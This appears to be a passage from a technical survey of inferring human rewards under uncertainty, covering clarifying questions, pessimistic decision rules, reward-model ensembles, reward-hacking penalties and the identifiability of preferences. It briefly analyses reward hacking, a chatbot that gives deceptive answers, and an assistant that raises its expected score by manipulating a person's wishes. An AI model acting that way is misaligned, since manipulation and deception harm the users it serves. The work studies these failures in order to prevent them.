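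A machine can also use the off-switch calculation to decide when to ask a question. In the first example, a reliable answer raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the person is less than 4. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list possible meanings of a request and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to candidate questions, estimates how much better the assistant would do with each answer, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the burden of asking.

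On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences without training. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percent better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often answered instead of asking, since a correction would provide as much information. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

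REVOIR's prior consists of the meanings the language model lists. If the user's real meaning is missing and no later message prompts the model to add it, the assistant underestimates how useful every question would be and may go ahead without asking.

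## Turning a posterior over rewards into an action

A machine that can't ask a question has to act on the posterior it already has. The simplest rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected reward. In inverse reward design, a plan's reward is w·φ, the weights times the feature counts, so its expected reward is

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

The right-hand side is the plan's score under the single reward function with the average weights. Two posteriors with the same average therefore lead to the same plan, even if one is nearly certain and the other is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, and add that planning this way would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". The uncertainty affects such a planner's choice only if the planner can still learn about the reward before committing to a plan, as in an assistance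 game.

According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), Bayesian methods that infer rewards from demonstrations often optimize the expected reward or the most probable one.

### Cautious decision rules

Suppose a robot draws ten reward functions from its posterior and treats them as equally likely. It can choose among three routes:

- a familiar detour, worth 4 under all ten
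- a shortcut over an unfamiliar floor, worth 10 under eight of them, 0 under the ninth and −20 under the tenth
- a path past an unfamiliar object, worth 5 under nine of them and 25 under the tenth

The table scores each route by its average, its worst case, the average of its two worst cases, and its average minus 0.1 times its variance.

| Route | Average | Worst case | Two worst cases | Variance penalty |
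|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 6 | −20 | −10 | −2.4 |
| Path past the object | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |

If the robot chooses between the detour and the shortcut, only ranking by average reward favors the shortcut. The path past the object scores higher than the detour under every sampled reward function, but the variance penalty ranks it lower because it penalizes rewards above the average as well as those below it.

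The fourth column shows an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over some worst fraction of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer it to value at risk, the level a plan reaches with a given probability. Value at risk ignores how bad the cases below that level are. The shortcut is worth at least 0 under nine of the ten rewards, so its 90 percent value at risk is 0, and it would still be 0 if the tenth reward were −20,000. CVaR is also easier to optimize. Brown and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program, which can be solved efficiently, whereas no efficient method is known for value at risk.

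Their robot maximizes a weighted mix of the average and CVaR, with the weight depending on the user's tolerance for risk. In the example, the shortcut beats the detour only if the average gets more than 7/8 of the weight. Brown and colleagues think a car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot that detects an unknown floor pattern can be less cautious.

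A defender of expected reward could reply that differences in stakes belong in the reward functions. If the tenth reward were −200 instead of −20, the shortcut's average would drop to −12 and an ordinary maximizer would avoid it. This is a good reply when the posterior gives disasters a realistic probability, so caution is mainly useful when designers doubt that it does.

Worst-case planning also comes in two versions. The robot can use the reward function that is worst for the whole route, or the one that is worst at each step. Suppose one sampled reward function gives −5 for gravel and 0 for sand, and another does the reverse. A route with one square of each scores −5 under the first version and −10 under the second, although no sampled reward function gives it −10.

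Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust in preliminary tests. They suggest this is because they had only a limited number of samples from an approximate posterior. The step-by-step version works if each dangerous terrain is penalized by at least one sample, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that penalizes all of them. If they are right, the step-by-step version's extra pessimism compensated for flaws in the inference.

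### What counts as no change

Every rule in the table except the average also depends on where each reward function puts its zero, which is a problem because that choice is usually arbitrary. Suppose the posterior contains two equally likely reward functions, and the robot can take action A or action B. The last two rows describe the same choice after subtracting B's value from the values of both actions.

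| Action | First reward | Second reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A, measured from B | −1 | 8 | 3.5 | −1 |
| B, measured from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction doesn't change which action is best under each reward function, and A's average stays 3.5 higher. But the worst-case rule now selects B instead of A. In general, if a designer sets one action's value to zero under every reward, worst-case planning will select that action unless another is better under all of them.

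Shifting all the features by a constant has the same effect, because it adds a different amount under each set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a shift in the training environment leaves the posterior from inverse reward design unchanged. The inference therefore can't determine the right zero, and someone has to choose it. They considered three options:

- Setting the value of the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
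- Setting the average feature counts from training to zero makes it try to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- Comparing each route with all the others available, under each reward function, roughly corrects for how much reward the environment offers.

The second option worked best in their preliminary tests. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. For example, staying put is sensible for a robot in a garden but not for a car in the fast lane. Brown and colleagues propose instead measuring each plan against the human demonstrator's performance.

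The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's comparisons of replies and then supplies the reward for training a chatbot. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if these constants differ between reward models, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. They train each model so that the two scores in every comparison sum to nearly zero.

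Other methods use existing behavior as the reference point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) fixes the average true reward at zero under the policy that produced the data, then takes the worst case over an ensemble. The uncertainty penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) grows with distance from a reference vector, typically the average features of the chatbot's replies before reinforcement learning. A designer who makes either choice treats the earlier behavior as the safe default.

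That default makes it hard to accept unfamiliar improvements, such as the pot of gold that Alice forgot to mention. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that considers only unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

### The optimistic and pessimistic formulas

Control as inference has its own way of handling an uncertain reward, and it makes the system less cautious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it by replacing the fixed reward r for each reply with a distribution p(r). The probability of the optimality event is still exp(r/β). Averaging over the possible rewards gives a probability of E[exp(r/β)], so the posterior over replies is

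π*(reply) ∝ π0(reply) × E[exp(r/β)]

This is the policy that a known reward of β ln E[exp(r/β)] would have produced. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this effective reward is

μ + σ²/2β

A normal distribution has no upper limit, so exp(r/β) isn't strictly a probability here, but the formula still works. Between two replies with the same average reward, the system favors the one whose reward is more uncertain. The cause is the same as in the earlier gamble that looked like a 69 percent chance, except that success is now attributed to a high reward instead of luck.

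For a cautious alternative, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q but pays a penalty for moving away from p. The effective reward is then the lowest value the adversary can achieve:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β D(Q‖p) }

The adversary's best choice is to multiply p by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Substituting this back gives −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], and for a normal distribution the result is

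μ − σ²/2β

Suppose β is 1 and a chatbot can give either of two replies, which are equally likely under the base policy. The first has a known reward of 1, and the second has a mean reward of 0.5 with a variance of 2. The first reply scores 1 under every rule.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Score of the uncertain reply | Probability of giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 62% |
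| Using the average reward | 0.5 | 38% |
| Planning against an adversary | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 18% |

In the first row, the optimality event raises the mean of the uncertain reward from 0.5 to 2.5, though nobody has observed anything. In the last row, the adversary lowers the mean to −1.5, and the penalty for doing so adds 1, for a total of −0.5. All three rows use the same beliefs about the reward and the same temperature. Applying Levine's repair to the reward, by holding its distribution fixed during the inference, gives the middle row, which removes the optimism without adding caution.

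The pessimistic formula also connects three common ways of combining an ensemble, a set of reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that the formula approaches the ensemble's average as β goes to infinity, because the growing penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities. It approaches the minimum as β goes to zero, because the adversary can put all the probability on the model that gives the lowest reward. The third method, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, matches the formula exactly for a normal distribution when the multiple is 1/(2β), and approximately for other distributions.

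The approximation can be poor. If eight of ten reward models score a reply 2 and the other two score it −2, the average score is 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2.

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Average minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score well below the lowest score from any model. At β = 1, it is less cautious than the exact formula. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because a few models give little information about the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent.

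They also acknowledge that using one β for both purposes is a simplification. In training, β limits how far the policy moves from the base policy, while in the adversary's problem it sets how pessimistic to be about the reward. A designer could reasonably choose different values for the two, so even with the theory, the designer still has to decide how much caution is appropriate.

### What reward-model ensembles achieved

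Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger model stood in for true human preferences. With best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped 25 percent of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain was up to about 75 percent.

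Averaging alone produced much of this gain, so part of the benefit came from a better estimate of the reward, not from pessimism. But with noisy labels, the averaging rule eventually overoptimized (true quality fell as n grew), while the worst-case and variance rules did not. With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

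Eisenstein and colleagues found less reason to prefer pessimism. The rules generally differed little in performance, though averaging was usually the best or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall. How much the reward models differed from one another mattered more than the choice of rule. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by a single reward model above the original model's summary in 85.3 percent of cases. The figure rose to 87.3 percent when the summary was chosen by averaging five reward models that shared their pretraining, and to 90 percent when the five had been pretrained separately.

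No ensemble could fix mistakes that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, roughly 50 percent of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8 percent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a corresponding result for averages. As the number n of independently trained reward models grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their average approaches that of a policy trained on their long-run average, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n. Adding models averages out their independent errors but not any bias they share.

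### Does the protection come from inference or pessimism?

Two recent experiments come closer to separating inference from pessimism. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) used small grid worlds with traps that gave a visible reward but were bad under the true objective. The agent measured its uncertainty by the disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated annotators. It then divided each action's estimated value by a number that grew with this uncertainty. The table gives the average number of trap visits at the end of training on the smallest grid.

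| Agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 16.2 |
| Estimates uncertainty but doesn't penalize it | 13.5 |
| Penalizes disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Penalizes disagreement among annotators only | 9 |
| Penalizes both | about 0 |

Estimating the uncertainty made little difference until the decision rule penalized it. The simulation also made the traps unusually easy to detect, because Singha programmed the annotators to disagree about them. If all three had liked a trap equally, there would have been no disagreement to penalize. Even the full method had a negative true return of −4.0, though this was much better than the baseline's −19.8.

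Dividing by uncertainty also brings back the problem of choosing a zero point for reward. If an uncertain action is worth −10 on average and the divisor is 2, its score becomes −5, so the agent prefers it to an action certain to be worth −6. The rule is cautious only when estimated values are positive.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, added a penalty without computing a posterior over rewards. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical replies to grade-school math problems. The network predicts badly on unusual replies, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system picks one reply out of 512.

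| Selection rule | GSM8K (familiar type of problem) | MATH-500 (harder math) | BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On the two less familiar tests, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical reply. Their penalty can therefore protect against reward hacking even though it isn't derived from uncertainty about what people want. It works when typical replies are fairly good and would be less useful for tasks where the best answer looks unusual.

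These experiments suggest that averaging over a posterior corrects independent errors, but that most of the additional protection against exploiting the remaining errors comes from pessimism. Pessimism needs an uncertainty estimate that is large where the reward model is likely to be wrong, and researchers don't yet have a reliable one. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the best method varied from case to case. It didn't test whether the estimates stay accurate once reinforcement learning starts to exploit the reward model.

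## Value judgments in the prior, the likelihood and the hypothesis space

Designers reveal some of their values when they choose a decision rule, because they have to say how much caution they want. A prior or a likelihood can also contain value judgments, although it looks more like a factual matter. A designer can often move a preference from the reward into the prior, or back, without changing what the system does.

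### Trading reward for prior

In KL-regularized RL, Korbak and colleagues write the best policy as π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Suppose an engineer replaces the base policy π0 with another one, π0′, that can produce the same replies, and also changes the reward to

r′(x) = r(x) + β ln[π0(x)/π0′(x)]

The product of prior and weight is then

π0′(x) exp(r′(x)/β) = π0′(x) × [π0(x)/π0′(x)] × exp(r(x)/β) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

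The new base policy cancels out, so the best policy stays the same. Every policy also keeps the same score J, because the logarithm added to the reward offsets the change in the KL penalty.

The table uses the example of the chatbot with plain, careful and deceptive answers, at β = 2. The last two columns replace the chatbot's base policy with one that makes all three answers equally likely.

| Answer | Original base policy | Original reward | Even base policy | Matching reward |
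|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 1 | 1/3 | 2.99 |
| Careful | 0.099 | 2 | 1/3 | −0.43 |
| Deceptive | 0.001 | 10 | 1/3 | −1.62 |

Both versions deceive 7.8 percent of the time. In the original, the reward strongly favors deception, but the base policy makes it unlikely. In the other version, the base policy neither favors nor disfavors deception, and deception has the lowest reward. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell which description is right. The same ambiguity applies to an active inference agent's prior preferences, which can be read as beliefs about the future or as a reward.

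Engineers are better placed than outsiders because they know which base policy they used and can change the temperature. If they lower β to 1 and leave the rewards unchanged, the original chatbot deceives 87 percent of the time and the other about 1 percent. They can also use the exchange deliberately. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets the reward to β times the logarithm of the ratio between a target distribution and the reference policy, so that KL-regularized RL produces exactly the target distribution.

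The exchange is possible because exp(r/β) is a weight that someone chose. According to Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, the policy is a literal Bayesian posterior only if there is a single joint distribution over the actions and some signal, and conditioning on that signal gives the policy. How much the signal raises or lowers each action's probability then fixes the differences between the actions' rewards, so a designer cannot choose the joint distribution and the rewards independently. As with reward models trained on comparisons, the posterior determines only these differences, not how good a situation is overall.

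### Trading probability for utility

Ordinary expected utility allows a similar exchange if the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. For an action a, a state s and any second distribution P′ that covers the same states,

Σ P(s) u(a, s) = Σ P′(s) × [P(s)/P′(s)] u(a, s)

The walker from the first section puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and takes the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it. A second walker puts the chance of rain at only 0.2, but has utilities that are three times as large in rain and half as large when it is dry. Taking the umbrella is then worth 15 in rain and 2.5 when it is dry, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 5 when it is dry. The expected utilities are again 5 and 4, so the second walker also takes the umbrella, despite doubting that it will rain, because they mind getting wet more.

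*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general result for two states: any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same choices if the utilities are rescaled to match. Economists usually get around this by assuming that money is worth the same in every state. A later version of the paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), gives a case where this assumption fails. A woman's husband is paralyzed, and she privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. She would enjoy money more if he recovered, so the bets she accepts reflect both her belief and her hopes for how they would spend the money. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory rests on this assumption, called the problem "serious" but said he was "willing to live with it".

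Tsakas proposes asking the wife about something in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband has a 50 percent chance of receiving an experimental drug instead of a placebo, and she thinks his chance of recovery is 10 percent with the placebo and 30 percent with the drug. She would then put the probability that he got the placebo at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent, if he recovers, and at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent, if he does not. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which he received, so her bets on that question reveal these two probabilities. Only those chances of recovery would produce them, so the bets also reveal what she believes about his recovery. The method works only if she is indifferent to which treatment he received, which can't be tested but is easier to believe than the assumption it replaces.

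Tsakas defends the distinction between belief and utility against theorists who say it doesn't matter because either version predicts the same choices. Tsakas argues that people often want a belief for other purposes, as when an investor asks a real estate expert about future prices without caring which house the expert would buy. The distinction also matters for an AI system whose probabilities other people will use in their own decisions.

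Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, can seem to strengthen the case for priors. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under suitable conditions, such as a finite number of states, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior. If the walker also owns a rain hat worth 3 in any weather, wearing it is inadmissible because the umbrella is always worth 5. No prior makes the hat the best choice. Taking the umbrella is best when the chance of rain is above one half, and leaving it is best when the chance is lower, so both are admissible.

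The theorem therefore gives a reason to act as if one had a prior. It doesn't single out a particular prior, and it takes the losses as given. It also doesn't show that the prior is anyone's belief, because it guarantees only a set of weights on the states, and a weight can reflect how much a state matters as easily as how probable it is.

### Rational people and perverse ones

When the unknown is what a person wants, the likelihood must specify how those wants lead to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior that the two produce together.

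Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. Each row of the table explains this perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the worst option | −1 | 0 |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In general, if a planner and a reward R fit some behavior, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward it is given and then acts as the first planner would. More observations don't remove this ambiguity, because it remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Without assumptions about the planner, an assistant also can't guarantee a small loss, because for any policy it might follow, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

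Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The third row is among the simplest explanations, because any explanation that reproduces the behavior already contains a program for it, and this one adds only a reward of zero.

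A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to include the size of each such effect. A prior that favors simplicity would therefore tend to favor the wrong explanation. This part is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined a realistic account. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation takes a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation first.

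Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which it can't get from observation. A designer might assume, for example, that people usually get simple choices right. This is normative because it determines what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions would let a system learn the rest from data.

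The weak assumption that people don't aim for what they hate rules out the fully perverse planner, but people disagree about milder versions. Someone who smokes a pack a day may enjoy smoking, or may be addicted and want to stop, and an assistant should buy cigarettes in the first case and perhaps not in the second. What the person says about it helps only if the designer has decided how far to trust such statements.

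Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet by Bob. Her hand is very strong, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She may want to win the money and judge from her cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Looking inside Alice's head might reveal which calculation she made, but only if the observer can tell which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's mood.

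### How small errors in the human model spread

A designer who accepts some normative assumptions still has to specify the likelihood numerically. Most systems model people as noisily rational, meaning that their choices are partly random but favor better options. How much harm does a slight error in this model do?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model of human behavior and any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behavior is as close to the model as one likes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof changes the person's probabilities at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, so Hong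 and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

Their optimistic result bounds the average squared error in the reward by

(2/c) × D(person‖model),

where D is the KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.04. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better psychology pays off. The main condition is that choices respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, raising the reward for chocolate should never make a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate the condition, but it seemed to hold for many natural biases.

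Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then inferred the position of the pad using models that mixed this policy with a near-perfect one. The inferred position was more accurate when the model contained more of the imitation policy. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number and each improved model included part of a policy already known to imitate the players. Researchers studying an unfamiliar bias would not have such a policy.

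*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares reward functions by how they rank policies rather than by how close their numbers are, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for tea are numerically close but lead to opposite choices. Its distance measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and at most 1 otherwise. By this measure, the slightest error about how much a person discounts the future, or about how the person's actions change the world, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one.

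Suppose a reward function adds 900 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it, and anyone who enters must leave on the next step. For someone who multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, the two amounts cancel, so an observer can't tell from that person's behavior whether the reward function includes them. With a factor of 0.91, they produce a net loss of 10. Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 would increase that loss to 10,000 and still have no effect on the behavior of the person with the 0.9 factor. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so errors of 0.01 in the factor are hard to avoid.

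Skalse and Abate show that an observer who misjudges how random people are, by assuming the wrong temperature, still ranks all policies correctly. But their analysis assumes that the observer knows the person's exact policy, so the assumed competence λ still matters in inverse reward design.

The two papers are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, which rules out cases like the room. Their bound can also be too loose to be useful. With four possible actions and rewards between −1 and 1, they bound the divergence caused by mistaking a discount factor of 0.9 for 0.91 at about 8.9 nats, before multiplying by 2/c. Skalse and Abate agree that a smaller hypothesis space could restore some guarantees, as long as it still contains the true reward. Those guarantees would then depend on the designer's judgment about which rewards to leave out.

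Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny arbitrary changes in behavior can ruin the inference. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they concede that their proof there shows the problem only for rewards very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. But excluding small rewards is not enough, because the shorter paper proves the result even when all rewards have the same overall size.

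Experiments with simulated people suggest that a wrong model of a person's irrationality can harm inference more than the irrationality itself. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan report that a robot's inference was much worse when it wrongly assumed noisy rationality. When the robot knew the kind of irrationality, it made far less difference which kind it was. In one grid world, a shortsighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

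The likelihood also has to specify what else the person could have done. If shoppers choose a product in flashy packaging because they had no way to judge the cheaper one, a robot that assumes they compared both will infer that they like the packaging. In the worst case, according to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), the robot believes the person's choice would be the worst one available under the true reward, so it moves strongly toward the opposite reward. Some errors about the options do less harm than others, so designers can try to err in the safer direction. Inverse reward design can have this problem too, because its constant Z sums over all the rewards that the designer supposedly could have written.

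### Is there a fixed preference to find?

All of these results assume that a true reward exists. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that this describes people well. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be put on a common scale. Someone torn between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no rate at which they would trade one for the other, but a reward function must include one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such tradeoffs. For broader systems, they propose standards that suit the system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on.

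*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that interaction with an AI system helps create the preferences the system is supposed to learn. People judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate, and they often come to value an option more after choosing it. A system that asks Alice to choose between two flights may therefore partly create the preference it records. The paper describes preferences as a state that changes over time, depending on what the system does and how it presents information.

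This matters for safety because a system could raise its score by changing people. Armstrong and Mindermann give a version of the problem in an appendix. Suppose an assistant can score 10 by serving a person's present wishes, or it can manipulate the person into wanting something very easy to provide. Manipulation would score 200 if the new wishes counted as genuine and 9 if they didn't. If the assistant gives the new wishes a 1 percent chance of being genuine, manipulation has an expected score of 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.9, so the assistant manipulates the person. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude that 1 percent, so a designer has to either exclude it in the prior or forbid the manipulation.

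A defender of inference can reply that Bayesian methods often track things that change, such as the position of a ship, so the hypothesis space could include preferences that change with time and context, or people with no settled preference on some questions. This is a good answer to the claim that change makes inference impossible. But suppose the system knows for certain that a person wanted to read novels in January and, after months of its recommendations, wants to watch short videos in June. Someone still has to decide which wish counts, even though the system has no facts left to learn.

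Existing methods implicitly decide which of a person's changing preferences to favor. Kanwal and Tran cite an analysis by Carroll and colleagues, which found that learning from demonstrations favors the preferences people had at the start, while learning from human ratings favors those they have after the interaction. A strict alternative accepts only actions that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. This test always permits doing nothing, and would often permit little else.

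Kanwal and Tran's own proposal still requires inference. They assume that each person has a true level of well-being over the whole interaction, which the system estimates and tries to improve. They add limits that designers would have to set, such as how much conflict the system may cause between a person's short-term wants and long-term values, and how much the person may regret the outcome at the end. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards also require inference, since a system could be uncertain what a good assistant would do in a new situation. Both proposals change what the system should infer and make the value judgments more explicit.

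### When evidence overrides the prior

Maximization involves these value judgments too, although critics of inference sometimes write as if it didn't. A designer who leaves lava out of a reward function has given it a weight of zero with complete confidence, and one who rewards high user ratings has decided that users' preferences at the time of rating are the ones that count. Writing down a prior and a likelihood at least gives other people specific assumptions to dispute. This advantage is smaller when the prior is a pretrained language model, because nobody can read its assumptions directly.

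Bayesians also usually answer worries about priors by saying that enough data makes the prior irrelevant. Suppose each observation is ten times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. The table shows how the probability of the hypothesis grows.

| Prior probability | After 2 observations | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 99.0% | over 99.99% |
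| One in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each observation has a likelihood ratio of 10, two people with prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 nearly agree after four observations. If the ratio is 1, no amount of shared data brings them closer. The ratio is 1 for Alice's lava weight on a map without lava, for a rational person compared with a perverse one who has the opposite wishes, and for the two versions of the chatbot at a fixed temperature. The prior keeps all of its influence in these cases, which include some of the choices that matter most for safety.

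Data is much better at settling ordinary questions, such as whether Alice minds grass or prefers nonstop flights, provided the likelihood is sound. If it isn't, or if the hypothesis space leaves out the truth, more data can make a system confident in the wrong answer, as in Mindermann and colleagues' test with a quadratic reward. An AI system may also have to act before much evidence arrives, so the prior can determine what it does in the meantime, even if later data would remove the prior's influence.

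### Can a probability be free of values?

Having the system output probabilities and people make the decisions would avoid many of these problems. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this division of labor is possible.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must decide whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Maximizing expected utility leads to the same conclusion. If releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, scientists should release a drug only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 99.9 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

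Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Other people can then combine those probabilities with their own values. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a veterinarian deciding whether to give it to a monkey need different levels of assurance that the vaccine is safe, so no single verdict can serve both of them. Each can instead compare the same probability with the level of assurance they need.

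Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. For Jeffrey, having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about that degree. That seems right for an ideal Bayesian, who never has to stop and accept anything. But real investigators have limited time and must at some point stop checking their data and models.

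Later critics have mostly attacked Jeffrey's position at this point. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts who examined the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which ones showed tumors, so someone had to decide how to classify the borderline cases before calculating any probability. A Bayesian could in principle assign a probability to each slide, but would then have to treat some other judgment as settled. Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), points out that advisers often have to translate their beliefs into a few standard categories, such as "likely" and "very likely". When a belief fits none of them exactly, the choice of category depends on which error would be worse.

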